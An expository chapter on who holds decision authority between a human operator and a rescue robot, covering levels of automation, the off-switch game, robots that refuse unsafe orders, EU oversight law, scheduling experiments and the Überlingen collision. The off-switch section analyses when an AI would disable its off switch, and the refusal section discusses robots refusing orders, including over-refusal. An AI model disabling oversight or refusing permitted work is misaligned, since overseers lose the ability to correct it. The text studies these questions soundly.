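*Decision authority* is the recognised right to settle a question, such as which corridor the robot takes. Someone has to exercise it when the operator has heard the robot's reason for preferring corridor B, has checked it as far as he can, and still prefers corridor A. The operator and the robot must agree on who holds this authority. If the operator thinks the decision is his but the robot's software treats it as the robot's, he may send a stretcher team down the corridor that the robot is about to enter.

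### Authority and four things people mistake for it

Authority is easy to confuse with *autonomy* (being able to act without help or instructions), *initiative* (starting an exchange or proposing an action), *competence* (being good at making a particular decision) and *responsibility* (having to answer for the outcome), but any of the five can occur without the others.

| What they have | Who has it, and why they have nothing else |
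|---|---|
| Authority | A volunteer whom the fire service has put in charge of routes for the day. She can't drive the robot, knows little about buildings and hasn't raised the matter, and the service has agreed to answer for her decisions. |
| Autonomy | A small crawler that roams the rooms by itself. It stops for anyone, sends no messages, often gets stuck and answers for nothing. |
| Initiative | A gas alarm that interrupts everybody. It can't act, can't tell gas from paint fumes, and nobody has to obey it. |
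| Competence | A structural engineer listening on the radio. She could tell from one picture whether the ceiling will hold, but she has no role in the search and stays quiet. |
| Responsibility | The fire chief, asleep at home, who has delegated every decision. He has never used a robot, but he will have to explain any death to an inquiry. |

Confusing autonomy with authority probably does the most harm. A robot may be able to drive by itself all day without having the right to choose its route. Another may have the right to refuse to enter a room full of gas even though it needs help over every doorstep. Mixed initiative doesn't confer authority, because it lets both parties propose a route but doesn't determine which proposal they follow.

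Authority also comes in different kinds. A party may have the right to choose the route, to veto a route without choosing another, or to assign the decision to someone else. An *override* is the power to cancel or replace another party's decision. People can have this power without the right to use it, since anyone standing next to the robot can press its emergency stop.

### Six arrangements

Under *fixed human authority*, the operator settles every disagreement, as the participants did with Azhar and Sklar's robot Fiona.

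A *fixed division by type of decision* assigns some types of decision to the human and others to the robot. The operator might decide which rooms to search, while the robot decides how fast to drive and when to brake. Fong and colleagues' split between strategy and execution is an example.

*Levels of automation* describe the steps between full human control and full machine control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels, and the table shows six of them.

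| Level | What the computer does | Who settles the route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Operator |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Operator |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Operator |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Operator until the time runs out, then the robot |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Robot |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Robot |

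*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels of automation separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The robot in corridor A might gather and analyse its range readings without help, choose a route only with the operator's approval, and then steer by itself. It would be highly automated but have no authority over the route.

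Automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore recommend choosing levels of automation mainly by their effects on the human, such as mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They treat reliability and the consequences of mistakes as secondary criteria.

The original scale has a single dimension, so more automation always means less human control. It can't describe a robot that works alone most of the time but is easy to redirect. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

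Under *adjustable autonomy*, the robot's level of autonomy changes during the work. A *transfer of control* gives a decision to the other party when some condition holds. For example, Fong's robots became more autonomous when nobody answered their question. One scheme has four modes, called tele, safe, shared and autonomous. In shared mode, the robot finds its own way but offers the operator scripted choices, such as whether to pass a blockage on the left or the right. In autonomous mode, the operator only assigns tasks.

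*Required agreement* means that nothing happens until both parties consent, as with a safe that needs two keys.

Under an *override arrangement*, one party decides and acts while the other can cancel the decision. If several people have overrides, designers need to rank them. The EU's Machinery Regulation ranks the controls on machines that lift people (EUR-Lex, 2026). As a general rule, the controls inside the carrier (the cabin or platform) override all other controls of the same movement except the emergency stop.

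### The argument from competence

One argument for giving authority to whoever is better at the decision runs as follows:

1. The purpose of assigning authority is to get the best result for the joint task.
2. The party more competent at a decision usually gets a better result.
3. Designers can tell in advance which party that is.
4. Therefore, designers should give that party authority over the decision.

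The more competent party may lack a crucial fact. For example, the robot may be the better judge of surfaces but not know that a stretcher team is in corridor B. If they have time to talk, the human and robot should exchange facts first and then let the better judge decide.

It is also hard to tell in advance whether the human or the robot is more competent. A record of past decisions helps, but a robot's record with doors and curtains may not predict how well it judges rubble. Designers can therefore give the robot authority only over the kinds of obstacle they have tested it on.

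Assigning decision authority can change who is competent. An operator who never chooses a route will lose the skill, so after a year the robot may choose better only because the operator is out of practice. The operator could keep the skill by choosing some routes himself, though some routes would then be worse.

The most serious objection is that some decisions do not depend mainly on skill. Whether to risk a firefighter's life to search a room that is probably empty depends on what people are willing to risk. Defenders can limit the argument to decisions where both parties agree on what a good result is. The argument then strongly supports letting the robot decide when to brake, but not which risks are worth taking.

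### The argument from responsibility

The rival argument gives the human the last word:

1. When a joint task goes wrong, a human has to answer for it, because a robot can't.
2. It is unfair to make people answer for decisions they could not control.
3. Having the last word gives the human that control.
4. Therefore, the human should have the last word.

Azhar and Sklar relied partly on this argument when they had Fiona give way to the participant.

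One objection is that the person held responsible may not be the one at the controls. The fire chief was asleep, and under the Machinery Regulation a manufacturer declares "under the sole responsibility of the manufacturer" that its machine meets the safety rules. Defenders can reply that each is responsible for something different: the manufacturer for the design, the chief for the instructions and the operator for how he used the robot. That is fair, but it supports dividing authority among the three rather than giving it all to the operator.

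Having the last word may also give a person no real control. An operator with two seconds and a dim image can do little to improve the decision, but still takes the blame for it. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. He adds that people don't always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how the system reached them. The natural remedy is to give the operator more time and better information. If that isn't possible, the argument no longer supports giving the operator the last word.

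Fairness also requires only that authority and responsibility go together, so designers could satisfy it by moving the responsibility. If the robot alone decides when to brake, its manufacturer can be held responsible for the braking. People probably decide more carefully when they will have to answer for the result, but a manufacturer that expects to pay for accidents has a similar reason to be careful.

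The two arguments conflict when the robot is better at making a decision that the operator is accountable for. In corridor A, splitting the question can often reconcile them. Whoever is more competent can judge whether the robot can push past the sheet, and the operator can then decide whether reaching the rear rooms is worth the risk of losing the robot.

### The off-switch game

A robot may have its own reasons to defer to a human, whatever its designers have told it about authority. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with an off switch that a human can press but the robot can disable. A robot that is certain of its goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal if it is switched off. The robot in the game instead aims to do what is best for the human and isn't sure what that is.

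The robot moves first. In the table, U is the value to the human of the robot's intended action. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't.

| The robot's choice | Result if the human would stop it | Result if the human would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act without waiting | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so a robot that waits gets the benefit of good actions and avoids the harm of bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

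Suppose pushing through the sheet in corridor A is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, because it may bring down rubble. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to an operator who is always right yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If he makes the wrong choice at rate e, deferring yields

`0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e`

The robot therefore does better on average by deferring when the operator's error rate, e, is below 0.4. Deferring to an operator who is wrong 10% of the time raises the robot's average from 2 to 5, while deferring to one who is wrong half the time lowers it to 1.

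More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is above 0.5, deferring to the human helps only while the human's error rate e is below 1 − p. This is the earlier rule for asking a question, with no penalty for asking. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good benefits from deferring only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

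In their own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

`P(the human allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))`

β measures how error-prone the human is. If β is 5, the human errs in about 12% of decisions when 10 points are at stake and in 40% when only 2 are. With p still at 0.6, the robot gains a lot by deferring on a 10-point decision and nothing by deferring on a 2-point one.

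Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a robot doubt itself more than the evidence warrants, so that it always defers, makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An overconfident robot, however, is hard to correct.

The game covers a single decision and leaves out what might be lost by waiting. It also assumes that the robot learns about U only from the human's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide whether to act. Later papers changed the game's mathematical form. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models U as drawn at random before the players move, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the exchange as a signalling game. According to the 2025 paper,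 a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational.

The robot in the game defers because it expects to gain, and it stops deferring once it estimates that the operator's error rate is above 0.4. The game therefore doesn't establish human authority. If the operator has a right to decide, the robot has to respect that right even when it estimates that acting alone would be better.

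### When the operator misreads the robot's confidence

The human in the game knows U, but the operator has to judge the sheet partly from what the robot tells him. If he misreads its stated confidence, he may allow more bad actions or stop more good ones. These errors reduce the value of deferring by different amounts, so they need separate rates. If he stops a share f of good actions and allows a share g of bad ones, deferring yields 6 − 6f − 4g. The error rates below are invented.

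| How the operator takes "I am 60% sure" | f | g | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended, and he checks the image himself | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| As near certainty, so he allows almost everything | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| As serious doubt, so he stops most actions | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

Acting alone yields 2. An operator who interprets 60% as near certainty therefore adds almost nothing, and one who interprets it as serious doubt makes the result worse.

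The robot may also draw the wrong conclusion from his answer. If he is the careful operator in the top row, his approval raises the probability that the action is good from 0.60 to 0.93. If he allows almost everything, his approval should raise it only to 0.61. A robot that mistakes a permissive operator for a careful one will be far too confident when it pushes into the sheet. This is another case of double counting, and it again helps if the robot asks what he sees before giving its figure. Its designers should also measure his error rates under his working conditions, with the robot's figure on the screen if he will see it there.

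### Four difficult cases

| Arrangement | The human is silent | There is no time | The order is unsafe | They dispute who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human authority | The robot waits | The robot follows its last order | The robot obeys | The operator decides |
| Division by type | The robot makes its own decisions and waits for the rest | Works if urgent decisions belong to the robot | The robot refuses if safety belongs to it | They argue about the type |
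| Levels of automation | At level 5 it waits; at level 6 it acts after the time limit | The robot can act at once only from level 7 | The levels don't cover refusal | Whoever set the level decides |
| Adjustable autonomy | The robot takes over after a set wait | The robot takes over if the rule covers emergencies | The robot obeys unless danger triggers a transfer | They argue about whether the condition holds |
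| Required agreement | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | The robot withholds consent | Nothing happens |
| Override | The existing decision stands | The existing decision stands | Depends on who has the override | Depends on how the overrides rank |

Requiring the human and robot to agree before acting works badly whenever doing nothing is dangerous. Giving the human fixed authority handles disputes well but fails if the operator is silent or gives an unsafe order. Combining arrangements therefore seems better than choosing one.

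When *the human is silent*, stopping is the usual safe default. The Machinery Regulation requires self-propelled rail machines for underground work to stop if the driver is no longer in control of the movement, according to EUR-Lex. But stopping may be the worst choice for a robot under a cracking ceiling.

Adjustable autonomy lets the robot weigh waiting another minute against acting alone. In the example above, an answer from an operator who errs 10% of the time is worth 5 and acting alone is worth 2, so an answer adds 3. Suppose each minute of waiting reduces the expected value by 0.5. If the chance of a reply in the next minute is 0.3, waiting gains 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average, which is more than the loss. Once the chance falls below one in six, the robot should act alone. A long silence is evidence that the radio is broken, so the robot should lower its estimate of that chance as it waits.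 If acting alone has a negative expected value, the robot should stay where it is, provided that standing still is safe.

When *there is no time*, only an earlier assignment of authority can help. Dividing authority by type of decision can let the robot decide whether to brake. The operator can also use his own authority in advance by ordering the robot to back out if the ceiling moves. An override helps little here, because cancelling a decision does nothing once the ceiling has fallen.

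### Refusing an unsafe order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a robot that can refuse orders. Before it accepts one, it has to consider five conditions:

1. Whether it knows how to carry out the order.
2. Whether it is physically able to.
3. Whether it can do so now, given its other goals.
4. Whether the speaker's role obliges it to obey.
5. Whether the action would violate a norm.

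The last two conditions concern authority. The robot recognises supervisors, who can give ordinary orders, and administrators, who can also set goals that supervisors can't. It combines obligation and safety in one rule:

`obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone ⇒ adopt X as a goal`

If doing X could harm anyone, including the robot itself, the robot has permission to leave X undone.

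In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot called Nao stood at the edge of a surface and a person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot's safety rule allows exceptions, so it said "Okay" and walked forward at the next command.

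The robot thus had a veto that the person could lift by giving a reason, but it never chose a different action for them. This seems a good model for corridor A. If the robot refuses to push the sheet because that may bring down rubble, the operator can reply that a firefighter has propped up the ceiling. The off-switch game suggests a different policy for ordinary doubts. If the robot only thinks the operator is probably wrong about the route, it should usually obey, as long as the operator is wrong less often than the robot.

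The published rules are too simple for a real rescue. They include no check that the person is close enough to catch the robot. They also treat any possible harm as a reason to refuse, so a search robot could refuse to enter any damaged building. And they count the harm an action might cause but not the harm of refusing, such as leaving a survivor behind. Briggs and Scheutz present the work as a proof of concept and leave tests with people for later.

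Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that robots must be able to reject commands that break moral norms and could harm people. They treat the wording of refusals as a second challenge. Wording matters because robots can influence people's moral judgments even by accident. Jackson and Williams reported in 2018 that a robot can do this just by asking a question.

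### Disputes about who decides

Suppose the rule is that the more competent party decides about corridor A, and the operator and the robot each rate themselves more competent with plastic sheets. They then need a second rule to settle who is more competent, and a third if they disagree about how the second applies. This *regress* continues as long as every rule depends on a judgment that either party can dispute.

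A transfer of control can cause the same trouble. If the robot takes over when the operator is "overloaded", the operator may insist that he is fine.

The regress ends at a rule that can be applied without such a judgment. "The operator decides" depends only on who the operator is, and "the robot takes over after 60 seconds without a button press" depends only on a clock. A third person can also settle the dispute if both parties recognised that person's authority beforehand. Stopping the robot prevents some harm while the parties argue, but doesn't settle who may restart it.

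A fixed rule will sometimes give the decision to the less competent party. That seems acceptable if designers use flexible rules for most decisions and keep one fixed rule for disputes about who decides. The fixed rule also has to cover disputes about which type a decision belongs to. Otherwise the operator can call driving through the sheet a question of route, the robot can call it a question of safety, and each will claim the right to decide.

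The roles in Briggs and Scheutz's system suggest how to do this. The operator could be a supervisor, with the right to give orders, while only an administrator could change who holds authority. Neither the operator nor the robot could then change the rules during a disagreement. People outside the corridor would hold final authority and would have to set the rules before the search begins.

### What EU law requires

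Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category with stricter duties, to allow human oversight while in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the requirement and explains that oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The person in charge of oversight must be able to understand and monitor the system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces four further abilities from the text:

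- to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output;
- to interpret that output correctly;
- to disregard, override or reverse it, or not use the system at all;
- to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These provisions require an override, but they don't require a human to approve every action. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers competence, training, authority and support, so a stop button would not be enough if the operator had no permission to press it.

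Article 14 will not apply directly to most robots. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where few of its provisions apply. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation for AI systems that count as high-risk because they are machines or safety components of machines. Software used only for convenience or better performance doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

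The Machinery Regulation already has rules for autonomous mobile machines. According to HMS Networks, an industrial communications company, a supervisor must be able to receive information from such a machine remotely and stop it safely. The machine must also be able to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor is ordering its actions. In effect, this divides authority by type of decision, since the supervisor directs the work while the machine itself protects against accidents.

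| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, for uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

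As of October 2026, none of these dates has arrived, and the older Machinery Directive still governs new machines. It will also be difficult to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button, may fall short of the AI Act's aim of reducing risk. A fire service could tick both items even if its operator couldn't tell from a dim image when to press the button.

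## Evidence on who should decide

The arguments from competence and from responsibility both depend on what happens when authority moves from a person to a robot. Most of the experiments described so far can't show this because they didn't change who had authority. In Azhar and Sklar's treasure hunt, the human had the final say with both robots. The MICoBot simulations varied who could start an exchange but not who could settle it. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did vary authority, by changing who decided how a team divided its work.

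### Three ways to share out the work

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) had 24 people assemble a Lego model in a laboratory laid out like a small factory. Each participant worked with a human assistant, played by an experimenter, and a wheeled robot called PR2. The model came in eight kits of parts. One worker had to fetch and check each kit, and one had to build it, which made sixteen tasks. The participant and the assistant could do both kinds of task, but the robot could only fetch, and it was slower at this than most people.

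Several constraints made the work hard to divide. The room had two fetching stations and two building stations, each with space for one worker. The team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and to complete one particular kit before fetching another. Participants first fetched and built all eight kits alone while the researchers timed them.

Each participant then did the whole job three times. In one trial, the participant wrote down who would do each task, using a list of how long each worker took. In another, the participant chose only their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the remaining trial, the robot allocated everything. The order of the trials varied between participants. In all three trials, the robot decided the sequence of the work and told everyone when to start.

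The robot planned with Tercio, a scheduling program from the same group. Tercio first looks for the allocation that gives the busiest worker as little to do as possible:

`minimise, over all allocations, the largest value of Σ_j A(w,j) × C(w,j) for any worker w`

Here A(w,j) is 1 if worker w gets piece of work j and 0 otherwise, and C(w,j) is the time w is expected to need for it. Suppose one allocation gives the three workers 400, 350 and 240 seconds of work, and another gives them 345, 330 and 360. Tercio selects the second because its busiest worker has 360 seconds instead of 400. It then builds a timetable by stepping through simulated time, and checks before each commitment that the team can still meet its deadlines. In this experiment it tried 25 allocations and kept the best timetable.

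The table gives the average times. Each total is the sum of the two averages above it, and the last row comes from *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay and Shah, 2014).

| | Participant allocated | Participant and robot shared | Robot allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (the researchers' "rescheduling time") | 315 s | 108 s | 30 s |
| Assembly | 582 s | 564 s | 520 s |
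| Total | 897 s | 672 s | 550 s |
| Work given to the participant | 401 s | 399 s | 352 s |

Teams were fastest when the robot allocated the work. They finished 347 seconds sooner than when the participant allocated it, but 285 of those seconds came from shorter planning. Assembly itself was only 11% faster.

The planning comparison also overstates the robot's advantage a little. The robot's planning time was always 30 seconds, which looks like a fixed allowance for the software rather than a measurement. Participants planned the whole job only once, with pen and paper, and would probably have become quicker with practice. Practice did speed up assembly, which took an average of 585 seconds in the first trial and 519 in the third. Assembly was faster by about the same amount when the robot allocated the work instead of the participant, but practice doesn't explain that advantage because the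 order of the trials varied.

### What the participants preferred

After all three trials, participants said they would most want to work with the robot again if it allocated everything. They were less keen on sharing the decision and least keen on having to allocate everything themselves. The researchers had expected people to like sharing the decision best. Participants had not been told their times, and their preferences had no significant relation to how long they had stood idle.

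Some participants objected to letting the robot decide. One wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Another expected workers to resent taking orders from a robot, and thought their loss of motivation would cancel out any time the robot saved. A participant who preferred sharing the decisions said some tasks were more fun than others, and choosing them was worth a slightly longer job. Among those who preferred the robot to decide, one had found planning for three workers a headache, and another liked that the team leader's ego could no longer influence the schedule.

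The headache of planning matters for interpreting the result, because participants could keep the decision only by doing the planning themselves. No trial let them review the robot's schedule and then approve or change it, although some suggested a similar arrangement, in which the robot assigns tasks and a person who is overwhelmed or bored can override it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will gladly hand over tedious planning, but much weaker evidence that they will gladly give up the final decision.

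### Why people gave themselves more work

When participants had a say, they gave themselves about 14% more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and Shah suggest that people may have doubted their teammates' abilities, wanted to spare them work, or wanted an important part in the job. The group later added another possible reason, the *planning fallacy*, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long others need. That seems less likely here, since participants could see everyone's measured times.

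Sharing the decision also seems to have changed the kind of work people chose. When participants could choose only their own tasks, they tended to fetch the parts for their own builds, whereas with full control they more often relied on a teammate to fetch them. Gombolay and colleagues found that participants worked more independently than under the robot's allocation in 58% of cases when they shared the decision and in 38% when they allocated everything.

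The difference was barely significant, and the researchers found it only by searching the data afterwards, but it makes sense. A person who has to choose before knowing what the others will do can only be sure of the parts they fetch themselves. Designers who divide authority between a human and a robot should therefore check what each knows when choosing. In the damaged building, an operator who picks his own rooms before seeing the robot's plan may avoid any room that depends on the robot clearing the way, even if that plan would be faster.

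### The same scheduler behind a human face

A longer version of the study, published in 2015 under the same title, adds an experiment that separates the effect of the robot from the effect of its software. Gombolay and colleagues ran the three arrangements again with 24 people, but replaced the robot with a human co-leader. The co-leader pretended to work out a schedule with pen and paper while an experimenter produced the actual schedule with Tercio. The co-leader also fetched kits at the robot's slow pace, and the experimenters told participants that the extra time was for an additional check of the parts.

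| | With a robot co-leader | With a human co-leader |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time when the participant allocated | 315 s | 220 s |
| Planning time when they shared | 108 s | 106 s |
| Planning time when the co-leader allocated | 30 s | 30 s |
| Participant's own work when they shared, compared with Tercio's allocation | 12% more | 11% less |

Assembly time again depended on who allocated the work. The speed gain therefore came from a good scheduling program, and a person reading out the program's schedules could achieve the same gain. This also means the PR2's age matters little, because a newer robot would change the fetching far more than the planning.

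The participants' attitudes depended on whether the co-leader was a robot. With a human co-leader, their ratings after each trial differed significantly between arrangements on only two of 21 questions, about how satisfied they were with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible. On both, their ratings were highest when the co-leader allocated the work and lowest when they shared the decision. When participants shared the decision with a human, they also took on less work than Tercio would have given them, while those who shared it with the robot took on more. Perhaps people trust another person to do a fair share but feel they must make up for a robot.

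The researchers also suspected that participants monopolised the robot by having it fetch parts for them. As published, the figures contradict this. The robot fetched more kits for the assistant than for the participant in 6 of 24 trials when the robot allocated the work, and apparently in 20 of 24 when the participant did. The two counts may have been swapped.

Participants felt that the human co-leader liked, understood and respected them more than the robot did. But Gombolay and colleagues argue that giving the robot authority improved people's opinion of it more than giving the human the same authority did. Their test is unreliable because it measured how much each person's ratings varied across the three arrangements, regardless of which arrangement they rated best. It also appears to have compared every person in one experiment with every person in the other, which turns 48 people into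 576 comparisons and makes the statistics look far stronger than they are.

The researchers recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, which goes well beyond what they tested. The job had one objective, speed, which is easy to measure. The scheduler was nearly optimal and had accurate times for every worker. The session lasted 90 minutes, while a factory worker might work with such a robot for years. The participants were students and young professionals who were not at risk of losing their jobs to robots. They had authority only over who did what, not over the order or pace of the work or whether to do it at all.

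The argument from competence requires designers to know in advance who will decide better. Here they knew, because they had designed a problem that software solves well. Gombolay and colleagues cite a study of aircraft carrier flight decks in which veteran operators using rules of thumb outperformed optimisation algorithms. A damaged building seems closer to the flight deck, because nobody can say beforehand how long it will take to search a room where half the ceiling has fallen.

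### Losing track of the team

A person who no longer allocates the work may also stop following it. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, using the same Lego job and the same three arrangements. They measured *situational awareness* (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next). This time, each of the 20 participants worked under only one arrangement.

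Everyone had three minutes to study the finished schedule. About 200 seconds into the job, the experimenters stopped the team without warning and asked what each member was doing, had done and would do next. They counted each wrong task a participant named, and each correct task they left out, as an error. A participant who thought the assistant was building kit D when he was building kit A made two errors.

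| Average number of errors | Participant allocated | Shared | Robot allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| About what the team was doing at that moment | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| About everything the team had done so far | 3.38 | 6.67 | 7.88 |

Participants whose robot allocated the work knew significantly less about the team's current tasks than those who shared the decision, and less about its past tasks than those who allocated everything themselves. The other differences in the table were not significant. Participants who shared the decision were less confident about what the team was doing than those who allocated everything, although their answers were no worse.

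Each arrangement had only about seven participants, and people remember a plan better if they wrote it. Participants also had to answer from memory, while an operator in a real search could look at a screen. Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who wants a robot to decide and a human to step in when it goes wrong, because the human would know less about the decisions they were overriding.

The experiment didn't measure how well people step in. The researchers asked who should do the remaining work if the robot dropped out, but they don't report the answers, and the job ended with the questionnaire. They cite a 1999 study by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, which found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked but left people performing much worse when it failed.

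Gombolay and colleagues advise leaving the main authority with the human if he is likely to have to intervene, or if a poor intervention would be costly. Otherwise the robot should have it. With the figures from the first experiment, this advice becomes a simple inequality. Suppose the human has to take over in a proportion q of jobs, and having lost track of the team costs D extra seconds each time. Letting the robot allocate everything saves time on average as long as

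`q × D < 347`

If a confused takeover wastes half an hour, the robot should allocate the work only when the human has to step in on fewer than about one job in five. The half hour is an invented figure, because nobody has measured D for this job. The inequality also covers only losses that can be expressed in seconds.

The person may not need to know everything all the time, though. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), based on interviews with 16 people who work regularly with human–robot teams, describes the awareness a person needs as changing during a task. The interviewees described strategies that humans and robots use to keep it at the necessary level. For example, a search robot could leave the operator alone while it maps empty rooms and update him just before it reaches corridor A, where he will probably have to make a decision. This takes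 less of his attention than keeping him informed throughout, but it works only if the robot can predict when it will need him.

### Having a say without having the decision

The 2017 paper also reports two experiments, with 18 people each, on how a robot should treat people's preferences when it allocates work. In one, the robot asked participants whether they would rather fetch or build, then followed their preference, ignored it or did the opposite. People wanted to work with the robot that followed their preference. A robot can therefore draw up the schedule itself and still give workers some influence over it. This might satisfy the participant who wanted the fun tasks, but perhaps not the one who minded no longer doing the thinking.

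The other experiment varied the kind and amount of work participants were given. They rated the robot and the team better when they got tasks they liked and when they were busier. When they had both, they felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, although the researchers had made sure all the schedules took about the same time.

That finding raises a doubt about the 2014 study's conclusion that people gave up control because they preferred to belong to an efficient team. If being busy with pleasant work makes a team feel efficient, people's impressions are poor evidence that they valued efficiency. They may simply have enjoyed the trial in which they had no planning to do.

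### Two instructions over Überlingen

The Lego teams had time to spend five minutes on a plan. On 1 July 2002, the crew of a Tupolev airliner had 36 seconds to choose between a machine's instruction and a human's. The Tupolev, carrying 69 people, and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at night near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet, and air traffic controllers in Zurich were responsible for them.

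Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft through their radio transponders and doesn't depend on controllers on the ground. It first gives a traffic warning. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory* telling the pilots to climb or descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

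| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend; TCAS tells it to climb | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and it does |
| 33 | The copilot points out that TCAS says to climb; the pilot in command answers, "He is guiding us down" | |
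| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster; the copilot mentions it again | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people died. The copilot had pointed out within three seconds that the instructions conflicted, so it is not clear that better communication in the cockpit would have helped. The crew had no settled rule for whether to obey the machine or the controller. All the pilots on both aircraft had received TCAS training, but BFU found that the published regulations on the system were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". According to FlightGlobal's *Only crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguity in the international rules had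 led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret the required response differently.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. The sequence of events suggests that it mattered more that both crews follow the same rule than which rule they followed. If both had put TCAS first, the Boeing would have descended and the Tupolev would have climbed. If both had put the controller first, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing, which the controller had not told to leave its level, would have stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below that level when they collided, so the aircraft would probably have missed each other either way.

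There were still good reasons to favor TCAS over the controller. TCAS gave both crews coordinated advice at the same moment, while the controller instructed only one crew, too late to guarantee the required distance between the aircraft. He was also working alone, and BFU found that his employer had for years tolerated one controller resting at quiet times of night while the other worked. Controllers learned of a TCAS advisory only when a crew reported it, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it.

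The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, afterwards made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew has reported an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

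A robot's designers could copy several features of this rule. It gives the machine authority over only one decision, whether to go up or down in the last seconds before a possible collision, and leaves the rest of the route to the controller. An audible advisory triggers the rule, so nobody has to judge whether the situation is urgent enough or who is more competent. The rule also requires the controller, who has no authority over that decision, to stop giving instructions. Pilots must still judge whether the exception for danger to the aircraft applies.

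In the damaged building, a standing order to back out if the ceiling moves would become a similar rule if it overrode the operator's latest instruction and he sent no new route until the robot reported that it was clear. He and the stretcher team would both have to know the rule beforehand. If the team followed his instruction to enter the corridor while the robot was backing out, they would repeat the pilots' problem on a smaller scale.

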